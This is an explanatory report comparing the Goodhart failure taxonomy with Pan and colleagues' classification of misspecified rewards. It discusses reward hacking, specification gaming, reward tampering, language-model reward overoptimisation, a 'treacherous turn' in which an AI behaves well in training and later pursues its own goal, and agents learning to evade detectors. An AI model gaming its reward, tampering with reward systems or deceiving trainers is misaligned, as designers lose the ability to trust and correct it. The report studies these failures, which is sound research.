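Picking the highest score is good advice only for some kinds of noise. *Embedded Agency*, an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example where the goal has a variance of 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a goal of −1, while a score of −8 means a goal of 2, so the lower score is the better choice. Someone who knows how the noise behaves can correct for it, but in realistic cases the calculation is often intractable, and it is only as good as its assumptions.

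Rare, very large errors can also make the highest scores misleading. Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test measures it perfectly except that a clerk wrongly adds 10 points to one score in a thousand. Applicants who score above 2 have an average ability of about 2.3. Applicants who score above 8 have an average ability of about 0.06, because the clerk's mistake produced practically all of those scores.

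The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* works out what happens in general as the threshold rises without limit, if the goal and the noise are independent. If the noise has light tails, as a normal distribution does, the expected goal keeps rising. If the noise has heavy tails, which make enormous errors less rare, and these are sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal eventually falls back to its ordinary average. It can't fall below that average, so even then the firm would do no worse than by hiring at random.

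*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same distinction in language models trained with a penalty for straying from their original behaviour. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy that earns an enormous proxy reward with only a small penalty, while its true reward stays low.

A commenter on the forum post objected to the assumption of independent noise. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. The commenter did not expect an error like this to behave like random noise.

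### Extremal failure

The dolls are an example of extremal failure, in which selecting for the proxy leads to states unlike those where the regulator observed the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds, model insufficiency and change in regime.

In model insufficiency, the regulator uses a simplified model of the relationship that is roughly right for ordinary cases. Suppose an investor wants farms with high yields but knows only how much fertiliser each farm uses. Each kilogram seems to add 0.05 tonnes of grain on the farms the investor has studied, which use up to 20 kg per hectare. The true gain from x kilograms is 0.05x − 0.0002x². At 20 kg, the simple rule overestimates the gain by less than 10%. But the true gain peaks at 125 kg and falls to zero at 250 kg, where the simple rule gives 12.5 tonnes. An investor who buys the farms that use the most fertiliser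 could end up with some of the worst yields.

In a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

Here x and y are constants. If a is 5, x is 0 and y is −10, a proxy score of 5 means a goal value of 5, but a score of 6 means a goal value of −4. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer correspond to storm damage in the usual way. The regulator will not discover this by studying moderate winds, however carefully.

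Garrabrant's abstract example shows how extremal failure differs from regressional failure. A proxy and a goal are normally distributed and correlated, except that no state can lie outside a large circle around the average. If the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5, with the proxy and goal measured in standard deviations, the expected goal is about 2.4 when the proxy is 3 and about 2.6 when it is 4. When the proxy is 4.9, the goal must be below 1, and when the proxy reaches its maximum of 5, the goal is exactly 0. Without the circle, the expected goal would keep rising with the proxy.

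*Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as especially frightening because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up, and weak optimisation may give no sign of it. This closely resembles the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues later reported. But extremal failure has to be sharp only when it comes from a change of regime. In the fertiliser example, the yield declines gradually beyond 125 kg, so an investor who each year bought farms that used slightly more fertiliser would have time to notice.

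Garrabrant suggests two remedies, regularisation, which penalises extreme solutions, and quantilisation, which chooses at random from the best few percent of ordinary options instead of taking the single best. If the proxy is wrong by c on average across the ordinary options, and the regulator picks at random from the top fraction f, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.1, the expected overestimate can be as high as 1 when picking from the top 10%, and as high as 10 when picking from the top 1%. The method requires a set of ordinary options that is trustworthy on average, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear where this would come from.

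When a reader of the 2017 post questioned one of its examples, the human taste for sugar, Garrabrant replied that a mismatch in unfamiliar conditions counts as Goodhart's law only if the optimisation itself causes it. The sugar example qualifies because people who wanted more sugar made it far more plentiful than it was when the taste was a good guide to nutrition.

### Causal failure

The original post defined a causal failure as intervening on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Its examples include eating caviar to become rich. The 2018 paper distinguishes three cases by where the regulator intervenes. A school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics can illustrate all three.

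In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. In an intermediary intervention, the regulator acts on something between the goal and the proxy. For example, pupils' understanding affects what they write on a test, which determines their grades, so a teacher who reveals the answers beforehand raises the grades without improving anyone's understanding.

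In the remaining case, someone intervenes on a shared cause. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose results are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains every pupil in this skill, results on both tests may improve, but pupils now differ less in the skill, so one result becomes a poorer guide to the other. The "collapse" here is a loss of information, which matters if somebody later selects pupils by their scores. The pupils need not be worse off, so a Goodhart effect in the paper's sense can occur without any loss of true reward.

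Causal failure doesn't require a mistaken belief either. A planner may know exactly which places have the most wind and still be disappointed, because building many windmills slows the wind.

Garrabrant distinguished causal failures from the other categories by whether they disappear when one only looks for cases where the proxy is already high, instead of making it high. Where possible, the regulator should therefore choose among existing cases. For example, a researcher can pick the algorithm with the best test results, since picking an algorithm does not change how well it works. Otherwise, the regulator should check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy.

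In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal failure, and thought that most AI did not act in environments where it would be a problem. A possible example has since come from language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues suggest that an answer's length and quality might both result from how much information it contains. A reward model could then learn to reward length, and training would produce longer answers that are no better.

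*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case. A hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality of an answer and its length, but length itself has no effect on people's preferences. An ordinary regression on length and a noisy measure of quality still gives length a weight of about 0.53, so adding two units of padding raises the reward by about 1.06 without improving the answer. The weight falls close to zero when a method first removes the part of the quality measure and of the preferences that length can predict. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce a length bias, but not that it explains what real reward models do. According to the studies from 2020 to 2026 collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), real reward models do reward length itself. The paper also reports that simply suppressing length can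 remove useful content, so length is not always just a by-product of quality.

### Adversarial failure

In an adversarial failure, another agent exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy. Garrabrant considered this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The 2018 paper divides adversarial failures by whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive.

Without an incentive, the agent simply has different goals and knows what the regulator will select for. The paper's model of this, which it names after Campbell's law (the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it), is short:

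regulator's proxy = regulator's goal + X
agent's proxy = agent's goal × X

Suppose an employer hires whoever does best at interview, and interview performance is ability plus charm (X). A recruitment agency wants its friends to get the job, so it sends the employer only charming friends and charmless strangers. If friendship and charm each count as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the agency forwards exactly the candidates for whom the product of the two is positive. If the candidates are about equally able, the employer picks a charming one, who must be a friend. The agency has not lied or changed anybody's score, and charm was unrelated to friendship in the full pool of candidates.

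A regulator who offers an incentive adds its proxy to the agent's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them. In the paper's model, the breeders found a cause of dead cobras that the authorities had not considered. An agent can also produce a cobra effect purely by selecting. For example, a surgeon who is paid according to survival rates might turn away the sickest patients.

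Garrabrant had little to offer as a remedy. Keeping the proxy secret may work against people, but probably not against a superintelligent adversary. Another idea was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything of their own. For example, a search for the fastest way to reach Mars would reject any plan that wasted time on somebody else's purposes. Garrabrant warned that this is not a good plan, partly because the fastest rocket might accelerate too hard for its passengers to survive, which would be an extremal failure.

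This agent may also be the AI system itself. Garrabrant's example is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during training because it is too weak to do otherwise, then later pursues its own goal. *Embedded Agency* adds that a search through a large enough space of possible programs is bound to find some that behave as adversaries. It also says that the four kinds of failure should appear at roughly increasing levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

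### Readers' objections

Forum readers most strongly criticized the categories at either end of this scale. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is much broader than the others, and that it refers to agents while regressional and extremal, and perhaps causal, have statistical definitions. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap or that they cover everything. The critic later accepted that the mixture might be the best anyone could do, but still wanted to subdivide the adversarial category.

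Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others. By then Manheim had also tried to divide it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) keeps regressional failure, the two extremal kinds and causal failure as the ways a single agent can go wrong, and lists five more that involve several agents. Some of these don't require hostility. In "accidental steering", for example, the relationship between proxy and goal might reverse once the proxy passes 10, while each of three agents can raise it by only 4. None of them could cause a failure alone, but together they raise it to 12.

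The same critic denied that regressional failure is an example of Goodhart's law. Taller basketball players may be better on average, but height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected for it and is no worse afterwards. On this view, "regressional" only describes the unsurprising fact that people who can't measure something perfectly won't optimise it perfectly.

Whether height gets worse as a measure depends on what it is used for. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that when the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero as the threshold rises. If the goal also varies more than the noise, the average value of the goal keeps rising, a combination they call "benign". The firm's test behaves in much the same way. With a variance of 1 for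 both ability and luck, scores and ability have a correlation of 0.71 among all applicants but only 0.27 among those who score above 4, whose average ability is 2.2. The score is a poor guide to which of these applicants is best, but choosing them was still a good idea. Regressional failure therefore fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires the relationship to collapse, but not a definition that requires a worse result on the goal.

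People who tried to apply the scheme also found examples hard to classify. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* considers someone who treats agreement as a sign of good reasoning. People tend to agree with the powerful, so this person may come to seek power without hostile intent. The post's author first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again. The author also suspected that regressional and extremal failures differ only in degree. Someone who looks for people who agree with them may find colleagues with the same training, which seems regressional, or, at the extreme, an exact copy of themselves.

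A reader replied that regressional and extremal failures are mutually exclusive, because a regressional proxy stops working as soon as one optimises it, while an extremal one works for a while first. The reader's example of a regressional proxy was an empty inbox, achieved with a filter that deletes all incoming mail. This is metric manipulation, a causal failure, by the 2018 definitions. Under those definitions, a regressional proxy normally keeps working when one optimises it.

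Recent papers use the labels loosely too. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies "regressional" to a correlation that breaks at the optimum, which sounds more like an extremal failure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) says the four categories separate harmless drift from optimisation that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. That describes the regressional and adversarial categories well enough, but an extremal or causal failure can do great harm even when nobody is seeking out that gap.

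Some of this confusion is inevitable because the categories were not meant to be mutually exclusive. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms "often occur together". Almost every proxy is noisy, so some regressional failure accompanies the other kinds. An adversary has to work through the other mechanisms, by making the noise worse, pushing the system to an extreme or intervening on the proxy. The cobra breeders are an example of both adversarial failure and metric manipulation. "Adversarial" therefore identifies who caused the failure, and one of the other labels is still needed to describe how.

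In a 2025 forum post, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes sorting the failures by what the regulator misunderstood. The regulator may be wrong about which things cause which, the shape of a relationship, or how the random parts behave. Causal failures are errors about causal structure, extremal failures are errors about shape, and adversarial failures are cases in which the world has changed since the regulator studied it. This makes Garrabrant's categories more like Pan and colleagues' list of mistakes, although the mistakes are in the regulator's beliefs and not in a reward function. It also requires every failure to involve a misunderstanding, so the planner whose windmills slow the wind must have understood wind incompletely, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant held that the planner need not have been wrong about anything.

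## Do the two classifications line up?

Krakovna and Kumar, two DeepMind researchers, matched a list of design problems to Garrabrant's categories in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), more than two years before Pan and colleagues published their own list. They started from an existing scheme that compares three descriptions of an agent's objective. The ideal specification describes the designer's wishes perfectly. The design specification is the objective the designer states. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. They inserted a model specification and an implementation specification to make a chain of five.

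Suppose the owner of a household robot wants a clean home with nothing broken (ideal). The robot's software can express only certain rewards, and one of those comes closest to the owner's wishes (model). The owner may write a worse one (design). A programmer turns it into code, which may contain bugs (implementation). The trained robot's behavior shows what it is pursuing (revealed).

Krakovna and Kumar assign a problem to each gap in the chain, and a Goodhart category to the first three.

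| Gap | Problem | Goodhart category |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | No reward of the chosen form captures the designer's wishes exactly | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer writes a worse reward than the best available, which leads to specification gaming or side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent tampers with the system that produces its reward | Causal |
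| Implementation to revealed | The agent does not behave as the code intends, for example by exploring unsafely | None in particular |

Their example of specification gaming is a boat race in which following the track earns more than any slight variation, but circling to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly earns even more. They classify this as an extremal failure through a change of regime. Their side-effect example is a robot whose reward ignores a vase, so it can earn the maximum reward either by going round the vase or by knocking it over. They classify this as an extremal failure through model insufficiency. Their tampering example is an agent that is meant to deliver diamonds but changes its reward function so that rocks count too.

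They had two doubts about the mapping. A badly chosen model could differ systematically from the designer's wishes, which would make the failure extremal rather than regressional. They also could not find a single place in the mapping for adversarial failure, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the designer's wishes and the running code.

The 2019 mapping also relies on a narrow meaning of "specification gaming". In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the term for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, such as a student copying a classmate's homework to get a good mark. Copying raises the mark without the student learning, so it is a causal failure by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, but the mapping classes specification gaming as extremal failure.

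### Sorting the nine proxies by mechanism

All nine of Pan and colleagues' proxies fall in the same gap in this chain. The simulators can compute the true reward exactly, so the true reward is the best available one, and the error arises only when the designer writes a different reward. If we follow the mapping, misweighting, ontological and scope errors are all extremal.

Outside a simulator, the same error could belong in a different gap. If a city can afford to monitor only its highways, its reward may be the best its sensors allow. The scope error would then fall in the gap between the ideal and the model, which Krakovna and Kumar call regressional. But pushing congestion onto side streets is a systematic failure, so their first doubt applies here.

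The next table uses Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions instead. The mechanisms in the last column are this report's own analysis. Neither Manheim and Garrabrant nor Pan and colleagues proposed them. "Guess" marks the cases where nobody has described what the agents did.

| Proxy | Type of error | Did larger networks lose true reward? | Likeliest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: penalises acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No | No failure to explain |
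| Traffic: penalises lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Extremal (guess) |
| Traffic: average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Extremal or causal |
| Traffic: speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Extremal or causal (guess) |
| COVID-19: penalises health costs too lightly | Misweighting | No | No failure to explain |
| COVID-19: ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Extremal (model insufficiency) |
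| Riverraid: too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | Extremal, but only with longer training |
| Riverraid: penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No failure to explain, apart from the bug |
| Blood glucose: health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | Extremal (model insufficiency) |
| *Riverraid: the bug that halts the plane* | *None* | *–* | *Extremal (change of regime) or causal* |

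The glucose case resembles the investor who chooses farms by how much fertiliser they use. At first, an agent can lower both the risk to the patient and the cost of emergency visits by preventing episodes of low blood sugar. Once few such episodes remain, it can reduce the risk further only by treating high blood sugar, which uses more insulin and, if the 2022 cost formula resembled the later one, saves almost nothing. The relationship between risk and cost changes gradually, which fits the gradual fall in true reward.

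"Extremal" appears in every row where something went wrong, so the label does little to distinguish these failures. Several of them could also go under another heading.

### Are the parked cars an extremal or a causal failure?

The argument for calling this failure "extremal" is that the agent's behaviour is so unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Speed and commute time are correlated in ordinary traffic, but the agent moved the traffic into a state where they aren't, which is what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by extremal failure.

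However, the speed need not be extreme. On the invented road, the mean speed is the same on a quiet day with the gentle merge as on a busy day with the ramp cars stopped, but the mean commute is much longer on the busy day. Since the proxy is the same on both days, the longer commute must come from how the traffic reached that speed. This suggests a causal failure, in which the agent raises the proxy in a way that does not help the goal.

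Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is whether it disappears when one only looks for high values of the proxy instead of bringing them about. The result depends on what one is choosing from. A planner who searched the records of ordinary traffic for the fastest days would find quiet days with short commutes, so the failure would disappear. But if the planner searched through everything the autonomous cars could do on a busy day, the fastest option would be to park on the ramp, and the failure would remain.

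Krakovna and Kumar suggest a way to reconcile the two readings. They say that regressional and extremal failures matter more for selection (choosing from a set of options), and causal failures for control (acting on the world). Reinforcement learning involves both, because training selects a policy by its score and the policy then controls the cars. Both labels therefore apply, "extremal" to what went wrong in training and "causal" to what went wrong on the road.

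If we had to choose one label, "extremal" fits the published definitions slightly better. The closest of the three causal subtypes is intervention on a shared cause, since the speeds of the individual cars determine both the average speed and the average commute. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's account, that kind of intervention makes the proxy less informative without necessarily harming the goal, whereas here it greatly harms the goal. In Krakovna and Kumar's version of causal failure, the agent raises the proxy without affecting the goal.

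Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments also include a clearer causal case. In a small grid world, a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The robot can therefore change how the tomatoes look without watering any of them.

### The missing political cost and the halted plane

Ignoring political cost looks like model insufficiency, in which a simplified measure works well until optimisation reaches the cases where the simplification matters. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' printed formula, new restrictions carry no political cost once enough people have been affected by the disease. A proxy that omits this cost is therefore almost exact for a government that waits until people are visibly ill. Agents with larger networks acted earlier, when the omitted cost is large. Manheim and Garrabrant describe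 the same mistake in machine learning, where a researcher fits too simple a curve because the more complicated terms are small in the available data. Gao and colleagues likewise treat a reward model that overlooks relevant features as a case of extremal failure, and compare it to the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Krakovna and Kumar's version of model insufficiency fits less well. In their vase example, the best policy under the true reward also earns the maximum proxy reward, and the only problem is that worse policies earn it too. Breaking the vase earns the robot no extra proxy reward, so even a tiny penalty for breakage would protect the vase.

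In the invented pandemic example with two governments, a tiny penalty on political cost would not change the agent's choice. The agent gains 4.8 points on the proxy by choosing the cautious government's early restrictions, which cause unrest. The weight on political cost would have to exceed 3.75 to reverse that choice, and the true weight is 10. A designer who included political cost but gave it a weight of 3 would have made a misweighting error instead of an ontological one, and the agent would have made the same choice.

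The Riverraid bug involves a Goodhart mechanism but fits none of Pan and colleagues' three types, because those types describe only the reward formula and the bug does not affect it. A plane that survives longer normally also flies further and passes more checkpoints, so survival and the game score rise together. This stops being true when the plane is stuck at the start of the level. We could call that a change of regime, because ordinary play contains no such state, or a causal failure, because the agent prolongs its survival without flying. Krakovna and Kumar's chain does cover the bug, since they count the environment's code as part of the implementation.

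### Could the experiments show a regressional failure?

In the simplest model of regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise. Pan and colleagues' proxies are exact formulas with no such noise. The glucose sensor is slightly inaccurate and the pandemic tests miss some infections, but those errors affect what the agent observes, not how the formula scores it.

Independent noise also can't be the whole explanation for the results. The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, which normally distributed noise would not have caused. Noise with heavier tails can produce a fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if large errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. But as long as the noise is independent, selection can't bring the expected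 goal below its average without selection, and the agents that Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded for average speed did far worse than imitated human drivers.

Gao and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning on language models. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models trained on its verdicts served as proxies. As the researchers optimised harder against a proxy, the large model's score rose and then fell. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy rated highest. For this method, the large model's score followed the formula

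score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence). If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. If β were zero, the score would keep rising.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets β as mostly extremal failure. It compares α with the steeper slope of the proxy's own score to find the regressional part. But it expects causal failure to look much like regressional failure in these curves, so scores alone can't always identify the mechanism.

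In a looser sense, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "tails come apart," regressional failure means that the option that scores highest on the proxy is usually not the one that scores highest on the goal. By our definition of misspecification, every misspecified reward fails in this sense. The looser meaning is most useful for cases that turn out fairly well. With the penalty for shooting in Riverraid, larger networks earned more true reward, but they would presumably have earned even more if trained on the game score.

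Pan and colleagues' correlation measurements may also include a little regressional failure. For each network size, they picked the snapshot of the agent that had earned the most proxy reward during training. If that reward came from a limited number of episodes, its high score was partly luck.

### Is the trained agent an adversary?

Adversarial failure requires another agent with a different goal, and Krakovna and Kumar describe this adversary as pursuing its goal by exploiting the proxy. On one reading, the experiments contain no such agent. A network starts training with random parameters and no goal, training pushes it only towards the proxy reward, and there is no evidence that it has a separate goal. Gao and colleagues also left adversarial failure out of their analysis, because they thought their models were not powerful enough for it.

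The other reading treats the trained agent as the adversary. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, an incentive adds the regulator's proxy to the agent's original goal. If the original goal is zero, the agent pursues only the proxy, which is what reinforcement learning aims for. In the model, the agent then finds a variable that affects the proxy but that the regulator had not observed or had observed only at a constant value. The ramp cars fit this well. Human drivers almost always merge, so a designer who watched them would have had no reason to consider what happens if a car stays put.

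The cobra breeders deceived the authorities, whereas the traffic agent only maximised the reward it was given. If maximising a proxy were enough to make an agent an adversary, every case of reward hacking in reinforcement learning would be adversarial, and the label would not help to tell these cases apart. It seems more useful to keep "adversarial" for agents that pursue a goal the designer did not give them. Krakovna and Kumar allow that a trained network can come to pursue an objective of its own, and they match one such case, a network that behaves well in order to deceive its trainers, to adversarial failure.

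### One type with two mechanisms, and one mechanism with three types

Even with these uncertainties, neither classification can be translated into the other. The sprinkler proxy and the pandemic proxy without political cost both contain ontological errors, at least as Pan and colleagues use the term. The sprinkler proxy rewards tomatoes that look watered instead of watered tomatoes, and the robot exploits it by changing how they look, which is a causal failure. The pandemic proxy leaves out a cost that rarely matters until the agent starts acting early, which is an extremal failure.

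In the bus example, all three types of misspecified reward lead to extremal failure. Each faulty proxy ranks the weak agent's two plans correctly but ranks the full-speed plan, which only a stronger agent can carry out, above the better one. This happens whether the designer underweighted comfort, measured braking instead of comfort, or surveyed only the main road.

### What each classification suggests as a repair

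A designer who knows the type of error knows which part of the reward to rewrite. The designer can fix a misweighting by changing the weight, an ontological error by using a different quantity or adding one, and a scope error by measuring more roads or more hours. The designer can make these repairs without knowing how the agent trains. But the designer has to find the error first, and the categories of Goodhart failure help little with that. For example, a designer who classified the parked cars as "extremal" would still not know to replace speed with commute time.

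Knowing the mechanism helps in choosing how to limit or redirect the optimisation. For extremal failures, Krakovna and Kumar describe remedies that take the proxy less literally, including quantilisation, which Garrabrant also suggested, and not relying on the written reward in situations the designer did not have in mind. For tampering, they suggest removing the agent's incentive to interfere, for example by changing what its reward depends on. Such measures can work even when nobody knows what is wrong with the formula. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for straying from ordinary behaviour depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, but not on why the correlation is imperfect.

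Their results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Training on the true reward shows what a perfect rewrite could achieve, and training on the faulty proxy with the penalty shows what a limit on optimisation could achieve. The penalty achieved about 84% of the true reward's improvement over the base policy in traffic and 86% for blood glucose, but only 11% for the pandemic. The pandemic result is probably low because the best policies there differ greatly from what governments ordinarily do, and the penalty discourages differences of any kind. Both approaches look better here than they would in practice, since designers rarely manage a perfect rewrite and the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty.

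*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* divides remedies for reward hacking in language models along similar lines. Some reduce what gets lost when people's wishes become a single score, and others limit how strongly training optimizes that score. The survey adds a third group, in which the evaluator keeps changing along with the model.

Gao and colleagues' formulas indicate when this third approach should help. If the designers replace the reward model k times during training, using fresh judgements each time, the expected true score rises by βd log k. (This β comes from their formula for reinforcement learning, which has a slightly different form.) The gain comes entirely from reducing the part of the failure that they attribute mainly to extremal effects. Reducing the regressional part requires a less noisy proxy. Knowing the mechanism can therefore also help designers decide whether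 a new reward is worth making, though not what to put in it.

Limiting optimisation can also create new proxies. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector of suspicious policies to the training objective, but warn that the agent would then learn to evade it. The designers would need a detector that withstands optimisation, just as they had needed a better reward.

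## Why did the experimenters classify by design mistake?

Pan and colleagues introduce the three types with the words "To help interpret these proxies" and say nothing more about why they chose them. Their 2021 workshop abstract doesn't mention the types. Steinhardt's essay on changes that come with scale, which appeared on 11 January 2022, a day after the preprint, discusses phase transitions but not the classification. We can therefore only infer the reason from what Pan and colleagues cited, their other writing and what other people did in similar experiments.

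### Did they know the forum's categories?

The paper never mentions Goodhart's law and cites neither Garrabrant's post nor his 2018 article with Manheim. Steinhardt had probably come across them, though his co-authors may not have.

Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking. In its example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, so the designer rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours the bleach down the drain. The other five sources are goals that the agent can only partly observe, the complexity of the whole system, rewards that refer to abstract concepts, feedback loops, and the agent's access to the equipment that computes its reward. The list is older than Garrabrant's post, so it shows only that Steinhardt knew the law.

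A paper that Pan and colleagues cite and Steinhardt co-wrote provides better evidence about the categories. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) quotes Goodhart's law, retells the story of the cobras and cites Manheim and Garrabrant for the claim that proxies tend to collapse when somebody optimises them. The citation is in the June 2022 revision but may not have been in the first version, from September 2021. A co-author also doesn't necessarily know all of the roughly two hundred works a paper cites.

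Pan and colleagues also cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 work on quantilisation, one of the remedies Garrabrant suggested for extremal failure, and a 2019 paper on learned optimisation that Garrabrant wrote with four others. Steinhardt's essay also appeared on LessWrong, where Garrabrant had posted the four categories. Replying to a reader there, Steinhardt guessed that most people in machine learning would make predictions with 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended something closer to half and half.

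At least one of the three knew Goodhart's law well and had probably met the four categories, though this evidence doesn't show what Pan or Bhatia had read. The categories had also spread beyond the forum by then. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), for example, summarises all four.

In their review of related work, Pan and colleagues say that earlier research had concentrated on classifying types of reward hacking, but in their abstract they complain that nobody had studied it systematically. Judging from these two remarks, they seem to have thought that the field needed measurements more than another classification.

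### What can an experimenter decide beforehand?

To study a faulty reward experimentally, researchers must first write one, so they must choose a design mistake. The mechanism of failure appears only after an agent has trained, and it may be unclear even then. In the merge network, for example, we know what the agents did but can still argue over whether the parked cars are an extremal or a causal failure.

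*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had observed that work on reward hacking was mostly theoretical, and called for experiments like these that would induce the problem and test solutions. It also recommended looking for general causes of bad objectives instead of blaming each one on an incompetent designer. A list of three common mistakes fits that advice reasonably well, because it describes errors that any competent designer might make.

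*Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* follows the same order for a related problem, in which a robot infers what a person wants from the person's choices but is wrong about which options the person had. The researchers first divided the possible mistakes into classes, for example by whether the best option was open to both the person and the robot or only to the robot. They then tested the classes on a 20-by-20 grid containing lava. They could set up each mistake without first knowing how badly it would mislead the robot.

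This explanation works better for the nine rewards than for the three types. If Pan and colleagues had started from the types and built rewards to represent them, we would expect a more even design, perhaps with every type in every environment. Instead there is only one scope error, and the glucose simulator has only an ontological error. The phrase about helping to interpret the proxies also suggests that the rewards came first and the labels afterwards. If so, Pan and colleagues may not have made much of a decision about how to classify, and may just have described the faults in the rewards they already had.

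The four Goodhart categories would have been a poor way to sort the nine rewards anyway. Most of the failures look extremal, so sorting by mechanism would have put nearly all the rewards under one heading, while sorting by design mistake at least divides them into groups.

The mistakes were also unusually easy to describe, because the true reward and the proxy were both short formulas with named parts that a reader could compare. For example, "average speed instead of commute time" almost completely describes what is wrong with one of the proxies.

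### Research on how people design rewards

By 2022 some reinforcement learning researchers were already studying designers' mistakes as a subject in their own right, and Pan and colleagues cite one of the main examples. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on self-driving cars and chose ten for close study. One of their eight checks was whether a reward function ranks two trips in the order that people would: one in which the car drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the ten publications gave enough detail to calculate the scores, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

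Another check asks how many crashes a reward function would tolerate before it preferred to leave the car parked. If p is the probability of arriving safely and G is the total reward for a trip, the limit is where

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the reward is 1 point per kilometre minus 20 points for a crash. Staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving is 0.6. The car then completes an average of 1.5 trips for every crash, or 20 km of driving per crash, counting the half-trip that ends in one. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 20 km. At 1 point per kilometre, this break-even distance in kilometres always equals the penalty in points,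 so a designer who wants half a million kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of half a million points.

None of the nine published reward functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

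Pan and colleagues would call a crash penalty that is too small a misweighting error. Another of the eight checks is for missing attributes. Its example is a reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passengers' experience, so the car learns to accelerate hard. This example is very close to the traffic rewards of 2022.

Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. If the agent has made no mistake, the designer's mistakes are the natural ones to classify.

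They also wanted to judge a reward function without reference to any learning algorithm. A 2023 experiment by Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, shows why this is useful. It used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

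Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents achieved. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. In a smaller comparison, changing the learning algorithm but not the reward functions usually had a similar effect.

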